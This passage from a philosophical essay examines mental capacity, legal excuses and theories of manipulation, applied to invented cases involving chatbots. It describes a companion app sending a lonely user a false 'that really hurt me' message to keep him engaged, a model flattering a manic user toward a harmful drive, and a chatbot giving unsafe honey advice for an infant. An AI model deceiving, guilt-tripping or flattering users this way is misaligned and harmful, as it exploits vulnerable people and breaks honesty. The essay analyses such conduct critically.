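England and Wales have a similar test in the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*. A person lacks capacity for a decision if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way. The disturbance can be temporary, and nobody may infer incapacity merely from a person's age, appearance or condition. The Act does not list appreciation separately, and English assessors usually consider it under using or weighing information. The test's most useful feature here is that it applies to one matter at one time.

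Suppose Ines makes three decisions in one evening, on the fifth of her nine manic days. She chooses a film, sends her savings to a stranger who has offered to build her battery, and throws away her remaining tablets, so that stopping her medication is final.

She has the capacity to choose the film. She knows roughly what it is about and wants to see it. If she turns it off after ten minutes, that may be a symptom, but it doesn't show that she couldn't choose.

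Ines probably understands the decision to send her savings, since she can say how much she is sending and that she may not be able to get it back. But she may not appreciate how that risk applies to her. An assessor could test this by asking what she will live on if the battery doesn't work. A rash but healthy investor could answer that. If Ines can only repeat that the battery will work, she isn't weighing the risk, and she lacks the capacity to make this decision.

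Her decision to stop the medication is harder to judge because it dulls her, which is a real reason to stop. Appelbaum reports that courts have held that patients who do not acknowledge their illness cannot make valid decisions about treating it. He also cites research in which this lack of insight was the strongest predictor of incapacity among psychiatric patients. If Ines now says that she was never ill, by that standard she lacks capacity. But when she first stopped taking the tablets, she may have known that she had bipolar disorder and decided to risk a relapse, which would have been an unwise decision that she had the capacity to make. Her capacity to make the same choice can therefore change from one week to the next, and the dated chat messages may be the best evidence of when it changed.

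Capacity assessments can be unreliable. In one study that Appelbaum describes, five physicians watched videotaped assessments and agreed about patients' competence no better than chance. Their kappa was 0.14, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Giving physicians specific legal standards to apply raised it to 0.46. Another study estimated that up to 48% of 302 medical inpatients were incompetent to consent to treatment, and the teams treating them had noticed only about a quarter of these. Judging Ines's capacity from her messages is harder still, because the assessor can't ask her anything.

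### What different states tend to impair

Appelbaum warns that no diagnosis reliably predicts incapacity in a conscious patient, because almost every condition ranges from mild to severe. A compromised state is a reason to look for particular failures of capacity.

Impaired capacity is most strongly linked to dementia. It may affect more than half of people with mild to moderate dementia, and it affects everyone with severe dementia. Memory and understanding usually suffer most, and a person may follow an explanation but forget it before deciding.

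Psychosis and mania mainly threaten appreciation. A person may understand every word of a warning but not believe that it concerns them. Appelbaum reports that about half of patients in hospital with acute schizophrenia are impaired in at least one of the four abilities, and that people with symptomatic bipolar disorder may be similarly affected. Gutheil and Bursztajn (1986) caution in *Clinicians' Guidelines for Assessing and Presenting Subtle Forms of Patient Incompetence* that incapacity in mania, depression and paranoid states can be subtle enough to deceive both assessors and courts. So Ines's fluent, confident messages are poor evidence that she was fit to decide.

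Depression impairs capacity less often, in 20 to 25% of patients admitted to hospital with it, and milder depression may not impair capacity at all. These figures concern consent to treatment, so they can't simply be applied to suicide. Suicidal people usually understand that death is permanent, but they may be unable to believe that their pain could ease. Coates and Swenson point out that depression also stops people from seeing reasons, so that a sunny day no longer seems like a reason to go for a walk, and that it makes the remaining reasons harder to act on. Someone may know that they should ring a friend and not manage it. A calm final message to a chatbot is therefore weak evidence that the writer could weigh the decision, but the suicide alone doesn't prove that they couldn't.

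Heavy intoxication weakens understanding, memory and self-control in nearly everyone and can remove capacity altogether, but a couple of drinks usually won't. Coventry City Council's *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a public guide to the law, lists drugs and alcohol among the causes of incapacity. A person who can't remember a conversation may still have understood it at the time, because alcohol can stop the brain from storing memories. Whether people are to blame for getting drunk in the first place is a separate question.

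Acute grief seldom affects understanding. It can make the future seem unimportant, which distorts reasoning, and it disrupts sleep. Most bereaved people can still make their own decisions, so grief will usually reduce blame without removing it.

An adolescent's capacity depends on their age and the situation. Developmental psychologists generally find that by about 16, people reason almost as well as adults in calm conditions, but that self-control among friends or under stress takes longer to mature. A 15-year-old might give a sensible answer about self-harm in a doctor's office and act quite differently during an emotional exchange with a companion app at two in the morning.

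Emotional dependence on a chatbot is the hardest state to classify. Dependent users may have all four abilities. They can know that their companion is software and list the reasons to stop, yet still carry on. If that shows diminished capacity, the weakness is in reactivity, the ability to act on the reasons they recognize, but strong attachment to a person does not normally count as incapacity. The Mental Capacity Act would not cover it without an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. English law would be more likely to treat it as a question of undue influence, which depends partly on how the more powerful party behaved.

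### Insanity and diminished responsibility

Criminal law has had to decide how severe an impairment must be before it excuses a defendant. English judges drew up the oldest modern test of insanity in 1843, after a jury acquitted Daniel M'Naghten of murder. M'Naghten had shot the prime minister's secretary under the delusion that the governing party was persecuting him. Under the M'Naghten rules, defendants have a defence if a disease of the mind left them unable to know what they were doing or that it was wrong.

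The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute first published in 1962 as a pattern for state laws, provides a broader defense than M'Naghten. A defendant is not responsible if a mental disease or defect left them without "substantial capacity" to appreciate that their conduct was wrong or to obey the law. Brink and Nelkin explain that, unlike M'Naghten, this test covers loss of self-control as well as failures of knowledge, does not require total incapacity, and concerns the ability to appreciate the wrong, not just know of it. They consider it the better test because people who know what they ought to do may still be unable to do it.

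The judges of 1843 also laid down the rule that, if a person's only disorder is a delusion about some particular matter, a court should treat him as if the delusion were true. A man who kills someone because he falsely believes that person is about to kill him has a defence, since real self-defence would be lawful. If he kills because he believes that his victim has ruined his reputation, he has no defence, since revenge would be a crime even if the belief were true. The rule's obvious weakness is that it requires a person who is badly deluded about one thing to reason normally about what follows from it. The same would apply to a defendant whose delusion a chatbot had reinforced.

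In England and Wales, diminished responsibility is a partial defence that applies only to murder and reduces it to manslaughter. Defendants must show that a recognised medical condition caused an abnormality of mental functioning. The abnormality must have substantially impaired their ability to understand their conduct, form a rational judgement or control themselves, and it must help to explain the killing.

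None of this would help Ines much in an English court. She knew that she was driving and that speeding was illegal, so she was not insane under M'Naghten. The delusion rule doesn't help, because she would not have been entitled to speed even if the investors had been real. The cyclist survived, so she can't plead diminished responsibility, and her illness could reduce only her sentence. Under the Model Penal Code she would have an arguable defence. Brink and Nelkin complain that when courts can choose only between guilty and not guilty, some people are punished more than they deserve, since capacity comes in degrees. They raise the possibility of a third verdict. Moral judgement can already allow for partial blame, so an English conviction would not show that Ines deserved full blame.

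### Whether the standard should rise with the risk

It seems natural to require more capacity of Ines when she sends away her savings than when she picks a film. In *Deciding for Others*, the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock defended this view, arguing that a standard of capacity has to balance people's interest in deciding for themselves against their wellbeing, and that the balance shifts as the likely harm grows. A patient can therefore need less ability to accept a safe, life-saving treatment than to refuse it. Appelbaum agrees, citing a 75-year-old woman with a gangrenous foot who refuses amputation because she wants to die with her body intact. Her depression and confusion don't rule out a competent refusal, but he would require a relatively high level of performance because her life is at stake.

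Mark Wicclair objected that a standard of capacity that rises with the risk makes no sense as an account of ability. If a woman understands an operation well enough to agree to it, he argued, she understands it well enough to refuse. He also feared paternalism, because a doctor who thinks a refusal foolish can call it risky, raise the standard and then find that the patient falls short. The dispute remains open. Berens and Kim (2022), in *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, found that 22 of 41 publications supported such a standard.

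One answer to Wicclair keeps a standard that rises with risk but applies it to the whole choice. According to *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, a patient who is not competent to refuse a treatment is not competent to accept it either, because the task is to choose between the two. The danger of one option can still raise the standard for that task. This removes the odd asymmetry between accepting and refusing, but a patient who sensibly agrees to a safe operation might then count as unable to consent to it.

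It is more convincing to say that the ability required stays the same and the evidence required goes up. *Justifying risk-related standards of capacity via autonomy alone* (2021) and *Capacity, autonomy, and risk* both defend versions of this view. There are two mistakes to avoid, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* calls both of them moral failures: leaving someone unprotected who cannot decide, and taking a decision away from someone who can. Let L be the cost of wrongly leaving the decision to the person and C the cost of wrongly taking it away. If p is the probability that the person has capacity, it is better to respect the decision when the expected cost of doing so, (1 − p) × L, is smaller than the expected cost of overriding it, p × C. That gives:

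p > L ÷ (L + C)

If wrongly leaving the decision to the person is as bad as wrongly taking it away, we need only think it more likely than not that they have capacity. If wrongly leaving it to them would be nine times worse, we should be more than 90% sure. The person's mind is the same in both cases. Varying how sure we must be also fits the presumption that adults have capacity, which leaves most people's everyday choices alone. But some clinicians raise the standard for capacity itself when the risk is greater. *Difficult Capacity Cases*, an interview study of hospital psychiatrists, describes a woman with anorexia and a swallowing problem. One assessor found that she lacked capacity to decide what to eat. After a therapist concluded that the choking risk was smaller than previously thought, a psychiatrist found that she had capacity.

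The argument works for deciding whether to protect someone beforehand, but it would be a bad rule for assigning blame. If people needed more capacity to be responsible for more harmful acts, those who did the most damage would be the easiest to excuse. Brink and Nelkin suggest nearly the opposite, that a person may need less ability to be responsible for a clearly wrong act, such as an unprovoked assault, than for one where right and wrong are hard to tell apart. So modest evidence that Ines was ill could have justified her relatives in stopping her from sending the money, but the same evidence might not excuse her if she had hit her sister.

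### Being able to consent and being open to blame

It follows that someone can be to blame without being able to consent. Alexandra deserves some blame for robbing the shop, but a bank would be wrong to rely on her signature when lending her money. She needs little understanding to see that she shouldn't rob people, but much more to judge whether to take on ten years of repayments. English law reflects this difference. Children can face criminal charges from the age of 10, but the Mental Capacity Act's powers to make decisions on someone's behalf generally apply only from 16. If a companion app encourages a 14-year-old to threaten a classmate, the company may fairly say that she knew it was wrong. But it can't conclude from this that she was able to accept the risks of using the app when she clicked on its terms of service.

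A person can also be able to consent without being fully blameworthy. Appelbaum and Grisso's four abilities have little to do with self-control. The woman with agoraphobia could give valid consent to an operation, and Marcia might discuss her treatment sensibly from the couch. A user who passes every clinical test of capacity may still have been unable to act on what they understood, so a company can't use that result to show the user was fully to blame.

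### The disability-rights objection

Many disabled people have good reason to distrust judgments of capacity, since others have long treated a diagnosis as proof that they could not run their own lives. Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities gives them the same legal capacity as everyone else, meaning the standing to hold rights and make legally effective decisions. In General Comment No. 1 (2014), the UN committee that monitors the convention concluded that doubts about a person's mental capacity can never justify removing their legal capacity. It rejected even tests of how someone makes a decision, arguing that officials apply them mainly to disabled people and that nobody can accurately assess how another person's mind works. The committee said that states should instead help people to decide and that, where this fails, others should follow the best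 interpretation of the person's will and preferences.

Both complaints have some force. The five physicians who watched the tapes agreed barely better than chance. And under the Mental Capacity Act, only someone with an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain can fail the test, so a healthy gambler who refuses to think about his losses can't fail it. One reply is to improve the tests, since physicians agreed more when they had clear standards. Another is to drop the medical requirement and apply the same test to everyone. Brink and Nelkin's view supports this second reply. They hold that only the loss of an ability excuses someone, so mental illness, though it may explain the loss, is neither necessary nor sufficient for an excuse.

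The committee's alternative is also difficult to apply to Ines. When she is well, she wants to keep her savings, and during the episode she wants to send them away. To follow her will, her relatives have to decide which wish counts, and it is hard to see how they could do that without judging whether she could think clearly when she formed each one.

In 2009 the UN human rights office applied similar reasoning to criminal law, calling on states to replace defences based on mental or intellectual disability with neutral rules about the defendant's state of mind. If courts applying those rules considered only what Ines knew and intended, they would treat her like any other driver who speeds for the thrill, since she meant to drive fast and knew she was doing so. It would be fairer to excuse anyone, with or without a diagnosis, to the extent they could not recognise the danger or act on it.

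## Deciding whether the influence was manipulation

Ines's weakened capacity affects how much blame she deserves, but it doesn't show that either company wronged her. Whether one did depends partly on how the app influenced her. A friend who gives you accurate information usually hasn't wronged you if you make a bad decision with it, but a friend who manipulates you into that decision probably has. People who call a chatbot's influence manipulation are usually trying to identify this kind of wrong.

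Calling an influence manipulation doesn't settle whether it was wrong, though. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of an interrogator who seems to act rightly in manipulating a terrorist into revealing where a bomb is. The philosopher Allen Wood also warned against defining manipulation as wrongful influence, because we would then have to decide that an influence was wrong before we could call it manipulation. A useful definition picks out facts that we can check before judging whether the influence was wrong. Philosophers disagree about which facts these are, and it helps to test their definitions on a single invented message.

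Suppose Martin, who is 61 and has been lonely since his divorce, talks to a companion app every evening. He spends a weekend at his brother's house and doesn't open the app. On Sunday night it messages him, "You were gone for two days. That really hurt me." Martin knows the app is software, and we can assume it has no feelings. He feels guilty anyway, apologises to it, and turns down his brother's next invitation.

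### Bypassing reason and hiding the influence

One traditional idea is that manipulation bypasses a person's reason. Subliminal advertising would fit this definition if it worked the way people imagine, with a message too brief to notice making you want a Coke without any thought. Martin's message doesn't bypass his reason, because he reads it, thinks about it and decides to stay at home. Few everyday cases of manipulation would meet such a strict definition. If we loosen it to cover any influence that doesn't work by giving reasons, Martin's message counts, but so does dressing smartly for a job interview.

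Manipulation may work entirely through someone's reasoning. Breakey (2023) imagines Anna arguing with Bob. She gives him accurate, relevant reasons for a conclusion she believes, but withholds facts that she expects would mislead him. Breakey argues that she is still manipulating Bob.

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. For example, a surgeon who wants a patient to agree to an operation might mention its 90% survival rate but not its 10% death rate. This fits the definition because the patient, though told the truth, doesn't notice the wording's influence.

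Guilt trips are a problem for the view that manipulation must be hidden, because they are often obvious. Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, borrows an example from the philosopher Anne Barnhill. Janice has booked a trip to New York, and her father, who thinks the city is dangerous, keeps telling her that her parents will be sick with fear. She feels so guilty that she cancels. Klenk adds that, on this view, a devious salesman stops being a manipulator when a customer sees through him. Whether he manipulates would depend on how alert his customers are, and governments might try to make the public more alert when they ought to restrain the salesmen.

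The appeal to Martin's guilt is as open as the one to Janice's, but he may not know why the app made it. If the company favoured such messages because they bring users back, and Martin couldn't easily find that out, the influence is partly hidden. On this account, the influence would stop being manipulation once he read about the practice in a newspaper, even if the messages still made him feel guilty.

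### Trickery, pressure and weakness

Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them. Beliefs should be true, for example, and emotions should suit the situation. In the classic case, Shakespeare's Iago gives Othello a false belief about his wife and a jealousy she has done nothing to deserve. Martin's guilt is similarly misplaced, because his absence hurt nobody.

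Noggle's original account uses the influencer's own ideals, so it oddly implies that Janice's father isn't manipulating her, because he sincerely thinks she ought to feel guilty. The account also has trouble with nagging. A teenager who asks for a new phone forty times may wear a parent down without creating any false belief or unsuitable emotion. Noggle's 2025 account covers nagging by treating manipulation as influence that works through a mistake, such as acting against one's own better judgement. Martin may have made that mistake too, if he knew he would be better off at his brother's. Critics doubt that pressure always works through a mistake.

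Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King focused on pressure in their 1986 book on informed consent. They describe a doctor who makes it clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced but takes it to stay on good terms. Such pressure lies between persuasion, which involves none, and coercion, which is very hard to resist. Martin's case is similar, since he also gives in to protect a relationship. But manipulation doesn't require pressure, since Iago puts none on Othello. Pressure may not be enough for manipulation either. If Martin's brother truthfully said that a missed visit had hurt him, he would put the same pressure on Martin without manipulating him. The app's message seems worse mainly because it isn't true.

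Joel Rudinow wrote in 1978 that people try to manipulate someone if they try to influence that person's behaviour by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. The philosopher Moti Gorin gives an example that fits this definition well. An employee is competing for promotion with a recovering alcoholic, so he drinks in front of her, offers her drinks and praises drunkenness. He doesn't hide that he wants her to relapse, and eventually she does. The message to Martin is manipulation by Rudinow's definition if someone meant to deceive him or to use his loneliness.

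One of Rudinow's own examples is a problem for his account. A man fools a police officer into believing that he is suicidal, and the officer takes him to a psychiatric ward. The psychiatrist isn't fooled, but hospital rules oblige her to admit him. He seems to have manipulated her as well, although he neither deceived her nor used any weakness except one in the rules. A more general objection is that defining manipulation as the use of either deception or weakness doesn't explain what the two have in common.

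### Interfering with a person's response to reasons

Gorin and Massimo Renzo look for a common element in how manipulation relates to reasons. Gorin describes it as influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", which can happen even if the target reasons well. A salesman who says whatever will sell a car fits this description. Some of what he says is true and useful, but he would have said something false if that had worked better. The message to Martin also fits if the company designed the app to send it after any two-day absence, whether or not the user had a good reason to come back.

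This account may count too much as manipulation, since people who dress up for an interview aren't tracking the employer's reasons to hire them. It also leaves open which reasons count. Martin has some reason to open the app, which comforts him, and a better one to see his brother. He may also think he has a duty not to neglect a friend. We can't decide whether the message tracks his reasons until we know whether to consider his interests, his duties or his own view of them.

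In Renzo's 2025 account, manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that those people either fail to do what they should or do it for the wrong reason. Manipulators use the target's practical agency, which is the ability to act on reasons, for their own purposes rather than switching it off. Iago lets Othello find the handkerchief and draw the conclusion himself. In Martin's case, the message works because he is decent, and someone who didn't mind hurting others would ignore it. Renzo's account explains well why victims of manipulation often feel used. However, it still leaves open which reasons count, and it requires a manipulator who intends the interference.

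| Account | What makes influence manipulation | Is the message to Martin manipulation? | Is vulnerability part of the definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypassing reason | It works without any deliberation | No, because he thinks about it | No |
| Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | The target doesn't notice it and couldn't easily do so | Only if he couldn't easily find out why the app sent it | No |
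| Trickery (Noggle, 1996) | It aims at a faulty belief, desire or emotion | Yes, if someone meant him to feel misplaced guilt | No |
| Pressure (Faden, Beauchamp and King) | It makes refusal hard but not overwhelmingly so | Yes, though the pressure is mild | Indirectly |
| Weakness (Rudinow) | It uses deception or a supposed weakness | Yes, if someone meant to deceive him or use his loneliness | Yes |
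| Not tracking reasons (Gorin) | It deliberately fails to track reasons | Yes, if the failure was deliberate | No |
| Exploiting agency (Renzo) | It intentionally turns the target's agency against their own reasons | Yes, if someone intended this | No |

### Where the user's vulnerability comes in

Only Rudinow makes weakness part of the definition of manipulation, and he requires only that the influencer suppose the target has one. If the company sent the same message to a contented user with a busy social life, it might not be manipulation under the weakness half of his definition, unless the company assumed that its users were generally lonely. His account therefore makes it essential to establish what the company knew or guessed about its users. Vulnerability matters indirectly on the pressure account, because a message that one person can easily ignore may be very hard for another to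 resist. On the other accounts, vulnerability makes manipulation more likely to succeed and perhaps more harmful, but a healthy person can also be manipulated. Renzo's manipulators can rely on a strength, as the app relied on Martin's conscience.

To show that someone was manipulated, we have to look at the message and where it came from, not just at the person's vulnerability and poor choice. Sarah Skwire argued that the economists George Akerlof and Robert Shiller, in their writing on manipulative sales practices, were too quick to suspect manipulation whenever poorer people bought things the economists thought unwise. We can make the same mistake just as easily with people who are ill. Martin might have good reasons for preferring the app to his brother.

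### Whether manipulation needs an intention

Four of the verdicts in the table depend on what someone intended. But a language model may have written the message without anyone at the company seeing it, in which case perhaps nobody intended anything by it.

People can manipulate others without consciously intending to. The philosopher Kate Manne describes Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. The presents make the relatives feel guilty, which seems to be why she gives them, though she would sincerely deny it. Marcia Baron argues that to manipulate someone, a person need only aim to get them to do something and be reckless about how. This requirement is weaker than Renzo's, but the manipulator must still have an aim.

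The obvious place to look for an intention to manipulate is among the designers. If an employee wrote the message and set the app to send it to lonely users who stayed away, it is manipulation on nearly every account. The same is true if staff tested it against a neutral reminder and chose it because guilt worked better. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, doubts that we can usually establish such facts. Graff writes about the algorithms that select posts and advertisements on social media, but the difficulties are much the same for chatbots. A company's decisions may produce a result that no individual in it foresaw, let alone intended, and it is controversial whether companies or algorithms can have intentions of their own. Companies also control their public statements carefully, and an admission that they want more revenue doesn't show that they want to get it by manipulation.

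Graff is right about public statements, but internal emails and test results can reveal much more, including an intention that the company would never announce. Cases are harder to decide when there is no such intention to find.

Another approach is to look at the goal the company optimised the system for. *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* proposes that influence can be non-accidental without being intentional, if what the system optimises for explains it. If the company trained the app to increase the time people spend on it, and expressions of hurt kept people talking, the message is non-accidental. But that alone doesn't make it manipulation, since a novelist also tries to keep people reading. We still need one of the earlier accounts to show what is wrong with how the app keeps people talking.

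Jessica Pepp and three colleagues combine the two ideas in "Manipulative machines", a chapter in Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022). They start with accounts such as Barnhill's, in which manipulation makes people's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of ideals, usually against their own interests. Such accounts don't mention intention, but they count too many things as manipulation. Jane, who is superstitious about cracks in the pavement, is frightened by a streak of mud she mistakes for one. The mud gives her a false belief and a misplaced fear, but it hasn't manipulated her. Pepp and her colleagues therefore add that a behaviour is manipulation only if it occurs partly because it tends to influence the target, or others like them, in that way. This rules out the mud, which isn't there because it frightens people, but not Joan's presents, which depend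 on the guilt they produce.

They leave open whether "manipulation" already means this. Their main argument is that this meaning would be useful for regulation, because it would pick out systems that repeatedly produce bad influence, and nobody would have to judge what goes on in a mind.

On their view, whether the message Martin received is manipulation depends on its history. It is manipulation if training rewarded the app for bringing users back and expressions of hurt did so. But the model may have picked up the phrase from human writing, in which people whose friends ignore them often say they are hurt. If nothing in its training rewarded the effect on users, the message isn't manipulation, even though Martin feels the same guilt. It could become manipulation later if staff noticed that such messages increased use and kept them for that reason.

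Graff objects that it is often impossible to explain why a neural network produced a particular output, and that this shouldn't excuse the company. That is a fair point about a single message, but investigators could still compare how often the model expresses hurt before and after the company trains it to retain users. A sharp increase would be good evidence that the model expresses hurt because of the effect on users.

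Klenk's own definition puts the fault in how someone chooses a method of influence. People manipulate someone if they aim to make that person do, think or feel something, and disregard whether their method reveals any reasons the person has for it. In a later chapter, he compares this to the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between liars, who want you to believe something false, and bullshitters, who don't care whether what they say is true. Klenk first called this disregard carelessness. *Rethinking Manipulation* explains that he now calls it indifference, because "careless" suggested someone lazy and many manipulators plan thoroughly.

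This fits the companion app well. The company certainly aims to bring users back. If it chose its methods only by how well they worked, and never asked whether they showed users a reason to return, it manipulated Martin even if nobody planned to make him feel guilty. A company that tried to remove guilt-inducing messages but missed a few would not be manipulating anyone, though it might be at fault in other ways.

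But Klenk's definition is very broad. Parents who get a toddler into a coat by turning it into a game count as manipulating the child, since they choose the game because it works. Klenk accepts this and suspects that manipulation is often permissible. If so, calling the message manipulation doesn't show that it was wrong. We would also have to say that Martin is an adult who could have understood reasons, and that the company profited from not giving him any.

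On Klenk's definition, whether Ines was manipulated also depends on what the influence was for. The developer trained its model partly on users' ratings, so it was aiming for replies that people like. If it didn't care whether the praise gave her any good reason to feel brilliant, it manipulated her into feeling brilliant, and perhaps into carrying on the conversation. But nobody was aiming for her to drive at night, and no training rewarded the app for getting people into cars. So on Klenk's account, and on Pepp and her colleagues' too, the flattery may have been manipulation even though the drive was only a side effect. To blame the companies for the crash, we have to show that they should have foreseen where such flattery could lead.

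Graff judges online influence by its risks rather than by whether it is manipulative. Graff argues that such influence is wrong, unless something outweighs this, if it predictably risks undermining someone's autonomy and the influencer could refrain from it. Autonomy here means being able to act for good reasons, and for reasons that fit one's own commitments and plans. Graff compares this influence to exposing people to asbestos, which is wrong even if we never learn whether it caused a particular person's cancer. Messages like Martin's predictably tempt lonely people to neglect their friends, and a company could easily stop them, so sending them is wrong whatever anyone intended.

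One objection is that people are often irrational even when nothing is influencing them, so we can't assume they would otherwise have chosen autonomously. Graff answers that autonomy comes in degrees and that what matters is whether the influence risks making people substantially less autonomous than they would have been. This answer works even for Ines, whose autonomy was low but could still fall further. The drawback is that Graff's view implies only that the company wronged its users by exposing them to a risk, which leaves open whether the company is to blame for Martin's missed visit.

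### Finding fault when the accounts disagree

Someone assigning blame has to decide before philosophers agree on a definition of manipulation, and some philosophers think there isn't one. Shlomo Cohen argues that cases of manipulation only resemble one another to varying degrees. Barnhill recommends asking which feature of an influence led people to call it manipulation, and whether that feature is objectionable. Sophie Gibert goes further and argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some other right, but she then has to show that every wrongful case infringes one. Barnhill's advice is easier to follow because it doesn't depend on a theory of rights.

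Deception is the easiest to check, because the words are in the chat log. The app told Martin that it was hurt, and it wasn't. This may not have deceived him, since he knew it was software, but people can feel guilty about something they don't quite believe. A false statement in the log doesn't prove that anyone lied. For the company to be at fault, its staff must have intended such statements, known about them or failed to check for them. Tarsney argues in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards on deception and manipulation than we usually apply to people. That seems right for claims about feelings, because a friend who exaggerates how hurt they are does feel something, and an app can send the same message to a million people.

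Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone's weakness, and proving it requires evidence about the company as well as the message. Did the company know, or have data showing, that many of its users were lonely? Did messages like Martin's work better on those users, and did the company earn more as a result? If staff knew all this and kept the messages, they exploited lonely people, whether or not they also deceived or pressured them. This is usually worse than carelessness because they knowingly profited from someone's weakness.

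The company was careless if it should have checked how its app affected vulnerable people and didn't. Records of what it tested, which complaints it received and what it did about them can establish this even when nobody can explain why the app produced a particular message.

The app's reply that Ines's sister might be envious was misleading, because the app had no evidence of envy and the sister was right that Ines was ill. Nothing suggests that staff at either company knew about her episode or set out to profit from it, so there is no good case for deliberate exploitation. The case for carelessness is much stronger, at least against the deployer, because Ines had told the app about her diagnosis in the first week and four families had already written to the company about conversations like hers.

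## Deciding how far the influence excuses someone who harms others

Even if the deployer was careless, the cyclist who lost a leg may still blame Ines. Her family might answer that the app talked her into the drive. That is different from pleading that she was ill, and it isn't obvious how much it adds. Philosophers of free will have argued for decades about people who act as someone else has arranged, so their work is a natural place to start.

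### Manipulation arguments in the free-will debate

Determinism is the view that the past and the laws of nature together settle everything that happens, including people's decisions. Compatibilists think that people can be responsible for their actions even if determinism is true. *Compatibilism, Manipulation, and the Hard-Line Reply* illustrates their view with the example of Ruppert, who steals a car. He wants to be the sort of person who steals it, he can take moral considerations into account, and he would respond to good reasons not to steal it. Compatibilists think this is enough to make him responsible for the theft, whatever caused him to be this way.

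Derk Pereboom's four-case argument is meant to show that meeting the compatibilists' conditions isn't enough to make someone responsible. In all four cases Professor Plum meets those conditions, as Ruppert does, and kills White for personal gain. In the first case, neuroscientists control Plum's brain by a kind of radio and produce the selfish reasoning that leads to the killing. In the second, they programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, then left him alone. In the third, strict training at home gave him the same character when he was too young to resist it. In the fourth, he has a normal upbringing in a world where determinism is true. Pereboom thinks that Plum clearly isn't responsible in the first case, and he finds no difference between any case and the next that could make Plum responsible. He concludes that Plum isn't responsible in the fourth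 case either, because in all four, causes beyond Plum's control determined what he did.

Alfred Mele's zygote argument involves only one intervention. Diana, a goddess who can predict everything in her deterministic universe, assembles a fertilised egg so that the man it becomes, Ernie, will do a particular thing thirty years later. Nobody interferes with Ernie after that, and he grows up thoughtful and self-controlled. The argument is that Ernie isn't responsible for doing what Diana planned, and that ordinary people in a deterministic universe don't differ from him in any way that matters. Compatibilists can reply that if Diana's planning makes Ernie unfree, ordinary people do differ from him, because nobody planned their lives. If determinism alone is supposed to make him unfree, the example assumes what it should prove. Kearns (2011), in *Aborting the zygote argument*, considers four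 readings and concludes that the argument doesn't threaten compatibilism.

Michael McKenna gives what he calls a hard-line reply to Pereboom. In *Resisting the manipulation argument*, McKenna (2014) accepts that it is attractive to judge a radically manipulated person unfree, but resists that judgement. He works backwards from the fourth case. If it isn't clear that ordinary Plum lacks responsibility, and the cases are alike, then it isn't clear that manipulated Plum lacks it either. Demetriou, in *The Soft-line Solution*, defends a soft-line reply, which relies on a difference between the cases. The first case is the obvious target, because if scientists produce Plum's every thought from moment to moment, he hardly seems to be an agent. Pereboom later changed the case so that they intervene only briefly.

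Other philosophers think the difference lies in a person's history. Mele imagines Chuck, who enjoys killing and spent years making himself that way, and Sally, who has always been gentle. Overnight, brainwashers replace Sally's values with Chuck's, and the next day she kills a neighbour. Her state of mind is the same as his, but she seems much less to blame because she had no part in acquiring it. Fischer and Ravizza also make history matter, by requiring that the mechanism behind an act be the person's own as well as reasons-responsive. Harry Frankfurt held instead that if someone wholeheartedly endorses the desire they act on, how they came to have it doesn't affect their responsibility.

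### What carries over to ordinary manipulation

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the reprogramming in these examples global manipulation, to distinguish it from everyday manipulation such as guilt trips, flattery and nagging. It notes that few people have looked into whether the everyday kind might reduce freedom in a similar way on a smaller scale. The exceptions it names are Patrick Todd's 2013 article on manipulation and Todd Long's 2014 chapter on manipulation through information.

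We can't simply treat Ines as a milder case of Plum. Pereboom stipulates that Plum has every ability compatibilists require, then questions whether those abilities are enough. It's doubtful that Ines had them. The app also left most of her mind unchanged and made the drive more likely without guaranteeing it. And if Pereboom's argument succeeds, nobody deserves blame in the sense he has in mind, including the people who run the companies, so we can't use it to move blame from Ines to them.

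Othello is a better model. He kills his wife because Iago tricks him into thinking she has been unfaithful. Iago doesn't give him new values or take away his ability to think, and Othello could have questioned the evidence or believed his wife. Most people would blame both men. The deception makes Othello somewhat less to blame than a husband who killed with no evidence at all, but it falls well short of excusing him, because he would have had no right to kill her even if she had been unfaithful.

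In the free-will debate, Pereboom observes that Plum would be no more responsible if a machine that had formed by chance did the scientists' work. If that is right, an excuse depends on what the influence did to the person, regardless of whether anyone intended it. Ines's excuse is then equally good whether the flattery was manipulation or an accident of training. Whether it was manipulation matters much less to what she did wrong than to what the companies did wrong.

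The other point is how the person came to want to do harm. If a gentle man came to want revenge only after months of talking to a chatbot, that wish would be less his own than one he had held since childhood, which is some reason to blame him less for acting on it. But such cases may be uncommon. In the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, the chatbot usually endorsed something the user already suspected or hoped.

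### False beliefs and blameless ignorance

Influence can excuse someone by giving them a false belief, by impairing their self-control, or by putting them under pressure that few people would resist. With a chatbot, the most likely excuse is a false belief, since chatbots affect the world mainly through what people read.

Suppose Tomas, exhausted after a week of broken nights, asks a chatbot what will soothe his six-month-old daughter's cough. It recommends honey, which can give babies botulism, a dangerous form of poisoning. He gives her some, and she ends up in hospital. A good first test is whether the act would have been acceptable if the belief behind it had been true. If honey were safe for babies, Tomas would have done nothing wrong, so his belief may excuse him. Othello fails this test because killing Desdemona would have been wrong even if she had been unfaithful, as Iago led him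 to believe.

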